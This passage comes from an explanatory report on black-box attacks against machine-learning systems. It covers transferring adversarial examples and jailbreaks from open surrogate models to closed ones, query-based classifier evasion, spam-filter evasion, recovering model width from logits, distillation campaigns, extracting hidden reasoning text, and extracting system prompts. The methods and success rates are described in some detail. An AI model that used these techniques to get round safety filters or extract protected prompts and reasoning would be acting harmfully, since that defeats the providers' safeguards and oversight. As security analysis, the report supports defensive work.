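
The surrogate doesn't have to match the target closely. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, following the gradient shifted the gap between "cat" and "dog" by about 4.8, while random changes shifted it by about 0.09. If the attacker instead uses the gradient of a surrogate that agrees with the target on only 60% of those directions, the wrong 40% cancel most of the benefit, and the shift falls to a fifth of 4.8, or about 0.95. That is still roughly eleven times the shift from random changes.

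Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built surrogates with very little data. They collected about 100 pictures of handwritten digits, had the target label them, and trained a small network on the labels. They then used that network's gradients to alter each picture in a direction that quickly changed the network's answer. The target's labels for these altered pictures showed more about where its decision boundaries lay. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds turned 100 pictures into 6,400.

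Their main target was a classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on customers' data. The team uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and could query the resulting classifier, which was 94.97% accurate, but couldn't see its design or weights. It misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made on a surrogate. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, read only 67% of test digits correctly, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples still fooled MetaMind's classifier. The team also trained classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services and, with only 800 queries to each, made adversarial examples that fooled them 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively.

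These were easy targets because the researchers had set up all three themselves to read digits and allowed each pixel to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Photographs of traffic signs were harder to attack, and 64% to 69% of those attacks transferred. Attacks also transfer less well when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer rather than any mistake.

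After using 800 queries to build the surrogate, the team could make as many adversarial examples as they liked without querying the target again, and they made 10,000.

Four of the six researchers had earlier helped invent defensive distillation, and they now found, as Carlini and Wagner also did, that adversarial examples made on another network defeat it. Adversarial training worked better if the attacks used in training were strong enough. A network trained on changes of size 0.3 misclassified only 1.31% of examples of that size made on the surrogate, and 0.91% of those the team made using the trained network's own weights. Hiding those weights gave no measurable extra protection, because the network made few errors of that kind.

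A surrogate can be a different type of model from its target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler method, could both imitate several other kinds of classifier, including decision trees, which have no gradient.

### From open language models to closed ones

An attacker can download an open-weight model to use as a surrogate for another large language model. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open models to find a single piece of text that made models answer harmful requests. The text worked on nearly every request for several open models they had not used in the search, and it also drew harmful answers from the closed models ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard.

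Later attempts at this kind of transfer have been unreliable. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved attack, prepared on the open model Vicuna, that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but rarely on GPT-4 Turbo or two Gemini models. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so it may have been an unusually good stand-in for GPT-3.5.

GPT-5 was even harder to attack. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), every older attack failed against it, and the new one succeeded 18.67% of the time. But in many of the failed attempts on closed models, the model had already begun a harmful answer when a separate detection layer stopped it. The low success rate is therefore partly due to that layer and can't be credited entirely to hidden weights.

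Altered pictures prepared on an open model can also work against closed models that accept images. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average success rates for such pictures of 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rates varied widely with the set of test requests, and Gemini's ranged from 11% to 59%. All three models were old by 2026, but *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compared versions of commercial models and found that updates did not guarantee better resistance.

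*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that attacks developed on one model still work on others. Its attacks were developed against a single open-weight model and succeeded at high rates, without adaptation, on closed frontier models from other developers. Transfer between open models depended on the direction, and attacks that worked on smaller models often failed on the largest one. This suggests that large open models make better surrogates for developing attacks.

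Other evidence is weaker than it first appears. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that gradient-based attacks transferred from a small model to a larger one that stood in for a closed target, but both models were from the Qwen family. In a September 2026 interview, Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, discussed jailbreaks that had transferred directly from small open-weight models to frontier systems. CyberScoop's introduction to the interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026), names no study. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 paper, so he may have been describing its result rather than a new one.

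The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* summarises an explanation for the mixed record from Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Gibberish attacks, which researchers find by following a gradient, transfer less well than they used to because companies' training methods have diverged. Gibberish probably exploits accidents of a particular network, whereas an attack in ordinary language exploits how models respond to meaning, which they have to share to be useful. This fits the results above, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the explanation remains a guess. Gleave thinks attackers have largely moved on to searching for attacks directly on the target model. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes one such attack, which the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026.

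### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker can measure a slope by comparing the scores of two slightly different inputs, as in the rounding example. A picture has a separate slope for each colour value, and measuring each slope takes two queries, one with the value raised slightly and one with it lowered slightly. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so measuring every slope takes 301,056 queries. Together, these slopes make up one gradient, and an attack may need a new gradient for each of a hundred steps.

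Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixel values at once by adding a pattern of random noise to the picture. They queried the classifier, then subtracted the same pattern from the original picture and queried it again. If adding the noise raised the probability of the wrong answer they wanted, the pattern pointed at least slightly in a useful direction, and if it lowered the probability, the opposite pattern did. They multiplied each pattern by the difference between the two probabilities and averaged the results.

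The average is a poor estimate of the gradient. With n patterns and d values, where n is much smaller than d, a step in the estimated direction makes roughly √(n/d) as much progress as a step of the same length along the true gradient. For 50 patterns and 150,528 values, that is 1.8%. But the attacker can take this step after 100 queries instead of 301,056. Over many steps, the random errors largely cancel out and the useful parts add up. The attack also doesn't need the full gradient, because the classifier usually gives the wrong answer well before the picture has changed as much as an ideal attack could change it within the limit.

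This attack made an ImageNet classifier give a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen in advance for 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, using a median of 11,550 queries per picture. The attack could not change any colour value by more than 0.05.

Many services show a score only for their top answer, so the attacker can't see the score for the wrong answer they want. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting with a picture that belonged to the wrong class and gradually blending in the picture they wanted misclassified, keeping the wrong class as the top answer throughout. The median number of queries rose to 49,624 and the success rate fell to 93.6%. They also used this method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that recognised several thousand kinds of object but didn't publish the list or explain what its scores meant.

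### Finding a boundary from yes or no

A yes-or-no answer contains much less information than a score, but an attacker who chooses questions well can still learn a lot from a few answers. The one-number classifier in the rounding example answered "cat" for any picture brighter than 0.62. Suppose an attacker knows only that it answers "cat" at 0.8 and not at 0.5. They try the midpoint, 0.65, and get "cat", so the boundary must be lower. They try the next midpoint, 0.575, and don't get "cat", so the boundary must be higher. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers narrow it from 0.3 to about 0.0003. Ten more would narrow it to about a millionth of its original length.

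This works along any straight line between two inputs that get different answers. But when the input is a picture with 150,528 values, there are countless such lines, and most cross the boundary far from the picture the attacker wants to alter.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which moves along the boundary between the classifier's right and wrong answers. It starts with a picture that the classifier gets wrong, such as random noise. It takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original picture, and then a small step towards the original. If the classifier still gives a wrong answer, the attack keeps the new picture. Otherwise it goes back and tries another direction.

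The Boundary Attack's final pictures were about as close to the originals as those made with access to the weights. But on one ImageNet network, an efficient gradient attack needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations per picture, while the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million predictions, most of them to make an already small change even smaller. In one example, the attack started from a picture of a dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would have seen only a cat, but the network still classified the picture as a dalmatian.

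Ilyas and colleagues also attacked their classifier using labels alone. They replaced the missing score by adding random noise to a picture many times and counting how often the classifier still gave the wrong label. The attack worked on 90 of 100 pictures and took a median of 2.7 million queries. Later methods need fewer queries, and *ADBA* (2024) reports beating four other label-only attacks on six networks.

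Defensive distillation did little to hinder the Boundary Attack, which never uses gradients. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities, using only the names the models returned. The Clarifai models were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

A company might well notice someone using the Boundary Attack on its safety classifier. The attack adjusts its steps so that about half of the sideways ones fail, and each failure would be a blocked request. Over a million queries, someone trying to get a single input through could generate hundreds of thousands of blocked requests.

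### Learning a spam filter from what it blocks

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so query counts from attacks on image models don't apply directly to text. Spam filters are a closer comparison, and researchers started attacking them earlier.

Many spam filters were linear. They gave each feature of a message a weight, added up the weighted features, and blocked the message if the total exceeded a threshold. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much an attacker could learn about such a filter by sending messages and seeing which ones it blocked.

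If the features can vary smoothly, an attacker can recover nearly the whole filter. They start with one blocked message and one allowed message, and change the first into the second one feature at a time until the answer flips. They then get close to the threshold by repeatedly halving the remaining gap, and step back by a known amount, which they count as one point. If raising feature A by 0.5 gets the message blocked, A's weight is 2, and if feature B has to rise by 4, its weight is 0.25. Each measurement takes perhaps ten to twenty queries, so a filter with 1,000 features would take 10,000 to 20,000.

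Words are harder, because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no fast general solution is known. But a spammer only needs a message that gets through with few changes to the sales pitch. They can start with any message that passes and bring it closer to the pitch by undoing changes one at a time or replacing two changes with one. Lowd and Meek proved that the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes.

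Lowd and Meek tested their attack on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries and changed 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use. More than half of the results were within 17% of the minimum number of word changes. The attack could not start in 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other, because no permitted swap in the message body changed the filter's answer. Both filters stayed fixed throughout, and Lowd and Meek left open whether the same knowledge would help against a filter that its owner frequently retrained.

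*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends Lowd and Meek's result to a broader family of classifiers, again without requiring the attacker to map the whole boundary. But some classifiers resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that allows only two messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by guessing, and with 128 yes-or-no features there are 2^128 possibilities. The other message is as hard to guess as a 128-bit cryptographic key, but only because the filter rejects almost everything, which would make it useless for email or a public chatbot.

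### The Proofpoint case

The security company Proofpoint made this much easier by selling an email filter that wrote its scores into each message's header, a technical section that most people never open. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the customer's mail server could send the message back with the scores still attached.

Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published sets of scored emails and the code for training a copycat model on them. They could study the copy as much as they liked without sending Proofpoint anything. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they then used what they learned to write emails that got past the live system. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, describes the same risk.

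Proofpoint rated the risk as low. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company explained that the copied score was an intermediate figure that it did not use directly to block spam. It updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. A copy would therefore go out of date quickly. Neither the database nor Proofpoint gives a success rate against a fully configured system, so it is hard to say how much the copy would have helped a real spammer.

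Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for invalid addresses and said they could also remove the scores from the header. Removing the scores would not make the filter less effective, but some customers used them in other software.

### What rounding or hiding scores gains

Precise scores let an attacker copy a model with many fewer queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports that its most successful copies of commercial models depended on the detailed confidence values that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned. Logistic regression, for example, computes a weighted sum s and reports the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s). An attacker who sees p can calculate s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and threshold. A model with 1,000 weights and a threshold has 1,001 unknowns, so 1,001 well-chosen queries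 are enough to find them all. With yes-or-no answers, Lowd and Meek's method would need at least ten times as many.

Rounding removes some of this information. If a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, a nudge that changes the true score by 0.0001 changes the displayed score only about 1% of the time. But the attacker can first use the halving method to find an input at a rounding boundary, such as the point where the display is about to switch from 0.73 to 0.74. There, even a tiny nudge in the right direction changes the display.

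In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, hiding all but the top score multiplied the number of queries an attack needed by about 4, and hiding every score multiplied it by about 230. They mention that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions for its detector of indecent pictures, with the first 2,500 free. At that price, an attack would cost about $22 per picture with full scores and about $6,500 with only labels. Hiding the scores is therefore a real gain for the defender, particularly if the company also limits queries or bans accounts.

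Hiding scores looks even better by the cost test, because the attacker has to repeat the search for every new picture, which raises the cost per use, c, as well as the one-time cost, F. A surrogate removes much of that advantage. Papernot and colleagues trained one using only the labels Amazon returned, ignoring the probabilities that came with them, and could spread the one-time cost of their queries over thousands of attacks. A universal jailbreak likewise spreads the work of finding it over many uses.

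The table gives query counts from these experiments. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the rows show rough orders of magnitude. The per-picture counts are for very small changes to the picture, and an attacker who can accept a more visible change needs fewer queries.

| Access | What the attacker sees | Typical queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything, including the gradient | None, as the attacker runs a private copy |
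| All scores | A probability for every class | About 12,000 per picture |
| Top score | The top class and its score | About 50,000 per picture |
| Label only, direct search | The name of the top class | 1.2 to 2.7 million per picture |
| Label only, to train a surrogate | The name of the top class | 800 to 6,400 once, for handwritten digits |
| Passed or blocked | Whether a spam filter allows a message | 9,000 to 261,000 per message |
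| No queries during preparation | Only what a ready-made surrogate shows | None until the attack itself, which often fails |

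## What do withheld logits and hidden reasoning keep secret?

Detailed scores make a classifier easier to fool, and a language model's scores can also reveal some of its weights. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety. A year later, two groups of researchers worked out the width of other OpenAI models from scores the company gave paying customers.

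Someone can copy a model's abilities using only its text, without its logits or weights. So companies have begun to withhold some of the text too, mainly the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

### How the last layer limits the logits

A language model passes its input through many layers, which turn it into a list of h numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by W, a table of weights with V rows and h columns, to produce V logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Every logit is therefore a weighted sum of the same h numbers. V is usually much larger than h. For example, the open-weight model LLaMA 65B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers.

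The 32,000 logits therefore can't vary independently. The model's lists of logits for all prompts lie in the same h-dimensional subspace, much as all the dots on a flat sheet of paper lie in one plane within a three-dimensional room.

Suppose a tiny model has four tokens (V = 4) and a hidden vector of two numbers (h = 2). The rows of W are (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no", (1, 1) for "maybe" and (2, −1) for "never". A hidden vector (a, b) then gives the logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

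| Prompt | Hidden vector | yes | no | maybe | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the four logits in each row. Row B is not a multiple of row A, so the outputs need at least two dimensions. But row C is row A minus row B, and the row for any further prompt will also be a combination of A and B. The rank of the table, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others, therefore stays at 2 as more prompts are added. The outsider concludes that h = 2 without seeing a hidden vector.

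Rows A and B also contain a transformed copy of W. Reading down the columns gives (3, 1) for "yes", (1, 2) for "no", (4, 3) for "maybe" and (5, 0) for "never". These differ from the true weights but keep the same relations, so "maybe" is still the sum of "yes" and "no", and "never" is still twice "yes" minus "no". The outsider has recovered W up to a linear change of coordinates. They can't tell from the outputs which coordinates the model uses, because a different W combined with correspondingly different hidden vectors would produce the same logits.

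Services usually return log-probabilities instead of logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, and the method still works.

### Reading one layer of a commercial model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on open-weight models, where they could check the result. Because computers round numbers, real outputs are never exact mixes of one another, so the team looked for a sharp drop in how much each new dimension contributed. For five of the six models, their estimate was within about one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden vector of 768 numbers. They estimated 757 because the model uses only 757 of those dimensions.

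The team then turned to OpenAI's API, which customers' software uses to query the company's models. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose, a setting called logit bias. The team could recover the full list of logits by combining these two features. OpenAI permitted the experiment and confirmed the widths the team found.

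| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate for a third version in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $1,000 and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because errors in the data can only push the figure up and designers usually choose powers of two. Known models of that width mostly have about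 7 billion weights, so GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used a similar number for each token, though it may have stored many more.

Neither team got further into a model than its last layer. In LLaMA 65B, that layer has about 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, which contain non-linear steps that break the simple relation between weights and outputs. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

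By the cost test, hiding a model's width only raises F, the one-time cost of an attack. Once someone has published the width, nobody has to measure it again until the company replaces the model. One person could also pay to map the subspace and share the result with everyone else. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that reading one full list of logits from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 25,000 API calls, but only about 800 for someone who already knew the subspace.

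### Closing the gap, and what honest users lost

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Some of the possible changes protect much more than others.

A company can refuse requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. This makes the attack about ten times more expensive, which would raise the cost for the largest model in the table from $8,000 to about $80,000. That might deter a student, but probably not a rival company. Hiding log-probabilities does not stop the attack either. As long as customers can still adjust logits, an attacker can work out a token's logit from how much it must be raised to make that token the most likely one.

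Removing logit bias would work better, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But developers used logit bias to block unwanted words or keep a model's output in a fixed format. A list of forbidden tokens could replace it for some of these uses. Carlini and colleagues also described a decoy that adds random extra dimensions to the last layer after training. It made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions.

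When a company withholds logits, its customers also lose a way to check what they are buying. The subspace that a model's logits occupy can identify the model, because two different models almost never share one. Finlayson and colleagues could tell apart versions of one small open model, Pythia-70m, saved at different points in its training. If a model's logits change but its subspace doesn't, the company has probably altered the hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the company has probably retrained the whole model. The same test could expose a company that resells someone else's open-weight model in violation of its licence. For these reasons, Finlayson and colleagues thought that companies should keep providing access to logits.

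Protecting a model's width is probably a weak reason to hide its scores, because a competitor gains little from knowing the width. A better reason is that access to the scores makes it much easier to search for inputs that fool the model.

### Distillation needs only text

A developer can distil a language model (the teacher) by training a new model (the student) on the teacher's written answers to many questions. The student can have a different design and width, so distillation works whether or not the teacher's logits are secret. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but their terms of use forbid competitors from doing so.

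They also describe distillation as a safety problem. A student model learns the teacher's abilities from its answers, but the student's developer may not add equivalent safeguards. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting reasoning text, cites research showing that distilled models often lose the teacher's safety training. If the developer then releases the student's weights, anyone can run the student outside the original company's control.

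In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not sell access in China, and by its account the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

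OpenAI described a smaller campaign in September. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it shut the operation down. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but published no evidence for the link.

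All these numbers are the companies' own claims about their competitors, but Anthropic did describe the kinds of evidence it used, such as network addresses, shared payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of Moonshot staff. It also used the case to argue for controls on chip exports to China, which it already supported. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, makes similar accusations against six companies. Some of its details are puzzling. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

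If the figures are roughly right, distillers are hard to catch one account at a time. Anthropic's numbers work out to about 670 exchanges per account. OpenAI's come to four prompts per user over two days, fewer than many ordinary customers send in an hour. A company has to compare thousands of accounts to see that they are working together.

### Why companies withhold reasoning

Suppose a student model learns from a teacher model's answer to 17 × 24. The answer alone, 408, teaches it one fact. The teacher's reasoning shows the steps (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408), which the student can use on other numbers. On longer problems, the reasoning also shows which approaches the teacher tried and dropped, and how it checked its work.

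By August 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs showed customers only a summary of their models' reasoning. A cheaper, less capable model typically writes these summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary.

Both companies also sent customers the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that the customer's software could return it with the next request and the model could continue from where it had stopped. No one has reported that the encryption itself was broken. But a model has to read its reasoning to continue it, and it can repeat any text it can read. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the distillers manipulated the company's models into reproducing the protected text. They needed only ordinary API access. OpenAI also said that other companies'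 models had the same weakness.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracted hidden reasoning from GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared its length with the length each company reported for billing. The two differed by at most 1% for more than 99% of the questions. Matching lengths don't prove that the words match, but they suggest that the extraction was nearly complete, because a model making up a plausible substitute would be unlikely to produce the right length so consistently.

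OpenAI fixed the flaw and added further defences, which it described in November (summarised in O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Classifiers now look for leaked reasoning in the instructions that a model sends to outside software, and the API discards stored reasoning if anyone has edited the earlier part of the conversation. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

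If each attempt is independent, an attacker needs about two tries per piece of reasoning at a 54.0% success rate and about 500 at 0.2%. The defence raises c, the effort each use takes, by a factor of about 270, and gives OpenAI hundreds of failed attempts to notice. But these rates come from attacks that OpenAI thought to try, and the image-classifier defences in earlier sections also did well against the attacks their inventors chose. If someone finds a new way to extract the text, c could fall back to about two tries until OpenAI notices and fixes the flaw.

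### Does withholding reasoning slow down copying?

The companies report encouraging results. OpenAI trained some student models on a teacher's exact reasoning and others on summaries of it, using coding and defensive security tasks. According to O'Shei, the students trained on the exact reasoning did better, and still did better after a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and software rewards good results.

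Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. This estimate comes from real traffic, so in one respect it is more informative than a laboratory test. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so measured extraction would also fall if distillers learned to look like ordinary customers. The estimate also doesn't show whether the resulting student models are any worse.

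Outside research suggests otherwise. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a model that reads a question, the teacher's answer and, if available, the summary, then writes detailed reasoning that could have led from the question to the answer. This invented reasoning overlapped heavily with the teacher's real reasoning where the researchers could compare them. Student models trained on it did better at mathematics, science and coding than those trained on the answers and summaries alone. Anthropic says DeepSeek had already used a simpler version of the idea, asking Claude itself to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

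*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* presents a stronger challenge. It found that, after further reinforcement learning, students trained on data easily available from current APIs did as well as students trained on the full hidden reasoning. Differences in method may explain why this seems to contradict OpenAI's experiment. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and tested coding and security, whereas this paper used mathematics problems, where software can easily check and reward answers. With enough practice, a student may rediscover the steps that the teacher's reasoning would have shown it. If so, withholding reasoning mainly forces copiers to use more computing power, which would matter most when they are short of chips and in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

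Distillation is an unusual case for the cost test because defences can only raise F, the cost of building the student. Once the student exists, its owner can run it without querying the teacher, so the original company can't make it more expensive to use. While building it, though, the distiller has to pay for every exchange, and Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can get. Bans and blocked requests are therefore useful while the distiller is still collecting outputs.

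By a rough calculation, if blocking removed 99% of the reasoning from a campaign of 16 million exchanges, the distiller would need 1.6 billion exchanges to collect the same amount, or about 2.4 million accounts at 670 exchanges each. Few resellers could supply that many. But the distiller could settle for answers and summaries, which the company must keep giving customers, and make up the difference with invented reasoning and more practice.

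The protection also outlasts the first round of copying, because a student falls behind as soon as the teacher's owner releases a better model. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax's quick switch to a new version of Claude suggests that copiers copy repeatedly. A company that slows each round can stay ahead commercially. For safety, however, even one round may be too many, since a student that can help with a cyberattack keeps that ability when better models appear.

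### What the defences cost other customers

Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but customers may still have to pay for a blocked request. A business that sends a million requests a day could have several hundred wrongly blocked at a rate just below that limit.

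O'Shei objects to withholding reasoning at all. Customers pay for those tokens, and when a model works alone on a long task, its reasoning often shows the first sign that something has gone wrong. A summary may leave out what a careful reader would want to know. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* looked at 18 pieces of hidden reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for competition mathematics problems, and in nine of them the model stated the answer before deriving it.

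Some researchers have tried altering published reasoning so that people can still follow it but a student model learns badly from it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* shows that two earlier methods of this kind left visible oddities in the text, which a distiller could spot and filter out. The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless advise companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, while warning in the same document that distillers run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer flagged by mistake would also struggle to notice changes subtle enough to pass those checks.

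## Do hidden system prompts protect anything?

A system prompt can leak in the same way as hidden reasoning, because the model can repeat any text it can read. Many users' conversations also start with the same prompt, so one person who extracts it can publish it for everyone else.

### What companies write in them

System prompts often describe the model's role, the format of its answers and the tools it can use, as well as rules on tone and topics. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, disclosed a system prompt of 6,973 tokens when they asked to see it. Claude Code also hands work to helper agents with their own prompts, one of which forbids its agent to create, change or delete files.

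In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) compared the prompts Anthropic published for two versions of its Claude Fable model. The newer prompt has a long section telling the model not to reproduce lyrics or draw copyrighted characters. That section appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. The prompt also tells the model to warn people about dangerous drug interactions but not to advise on doses, and to avoid the word "genuinely".

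Companies hide system prompts partly for commercial reasons. Many AI products consist of someone else's model and a carefully written prompt, so a competitor who has the prompt can reproduce most of the product. Companies may also worry that attackers could use the prompt's safety rules to find gaps, or its tool descriptions to learn what the model can access.

### Why a model gives its prompt away

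An ordinary program can check a password without being able to display it. A language model processes the system prompt and the user's message together, so it has no such separation between using text and revealing it. If the prompt contains an instruction to answer in French, that instruction has to influence the output, and nothing in the calculation prevents the model from also copying it there.

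Developers can mark where the system prompt ends and train the model not to reveal it. But this training only makes the model less likely to reveal the prompt. The model may not recognise an unusual request as an attempt to get the prompt, or its training to be helpful may outweigh its training to refuse.

### How much people can recover

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured how often they could recover hidden prompts from 11 models, using 853 prompts from three collections. They could see only the models' text answers. They counted a prompt as recovered if their best guess contained at least 90% of its tokens in the right order.

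By that measure, they recovered between 68% (Alpaca-7B, a small open model) and 95% (Llama-2-chat-70B) of the prompts. They recovered 86% from GPT-4, at less than $1 per prompt. When every sentence had to match word for word, the rates ranged from 43% to 74%. GPT-4 and the Llama models had markers separating the system prompt from the user's message, but these did not stop the leaks.

A real attacker can't check an extracted prompt against the original, and a model may make up a plausible one. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by asking many times in different ways, since invented prompts tend to vary more between answers than real ones do. They trained a small model on 16,000 extraction attempts to judge from this agreement how much of the real prompt each attempt contained. For most of the models attacked, more than 90% of the texts the small model rated as very likely genuine were correct.

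They also tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, for which a version of the prompt was public. The text they extracted lacked three sentences of the public version and had one extra sentence. Repeated attempts gave the same differences, so Anthropic had probably edited the prompt in the meantime.

Most of those prompts were short, and the models are now old. In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested 41 commercial models with an AI agent that learned which approaches worked on each one. They counted an extraction as successful if the model described its instructions similarly each time, so their reported 100% success rate overstates what they recovered. Only Grok, xAI's model, gave the actual text of its prompt. In 68% of cases, the agent obtained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

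A model could produce a description like that from its training, without any hidden prompt. The team accessed the models through an API, where Anthropic, for one, does not apply the system prompts from its Claude apps. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to other models' outputs in the training data. Agreement between descriptions is therefore weaker evidence than the repeated wording that Zhang and colleagues looked for.

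The results are more convincing where the real text was available. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the text from Grok scored 0.89 against xAI's published prompt. The prompt from one of Claude Code's helpers scored 0.94 against a copy that others had taken from the program's installation package. Five deployed assistants averaged 0.70.

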